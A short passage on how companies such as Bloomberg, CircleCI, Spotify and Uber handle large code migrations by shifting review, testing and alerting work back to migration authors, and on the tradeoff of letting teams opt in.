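Companies can move some of the work back to the people who start a migration. Bloomberg and CircleCI do this by reviewing changes before sending them, and Spotify and Uber by automatically alerting the author of a failed change. Spotify also lets authors test a migration on temporary branches of all the affected repositories before any owner hears about it. For changes that its pipeline can't check well, Bloomberg is considering letting teams request the migration when they have time to deploy and verify it. Fewer pull requests would then go unanswered, but uninterested teams might never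 request the migration, and the company would have to maintain the old system for them.
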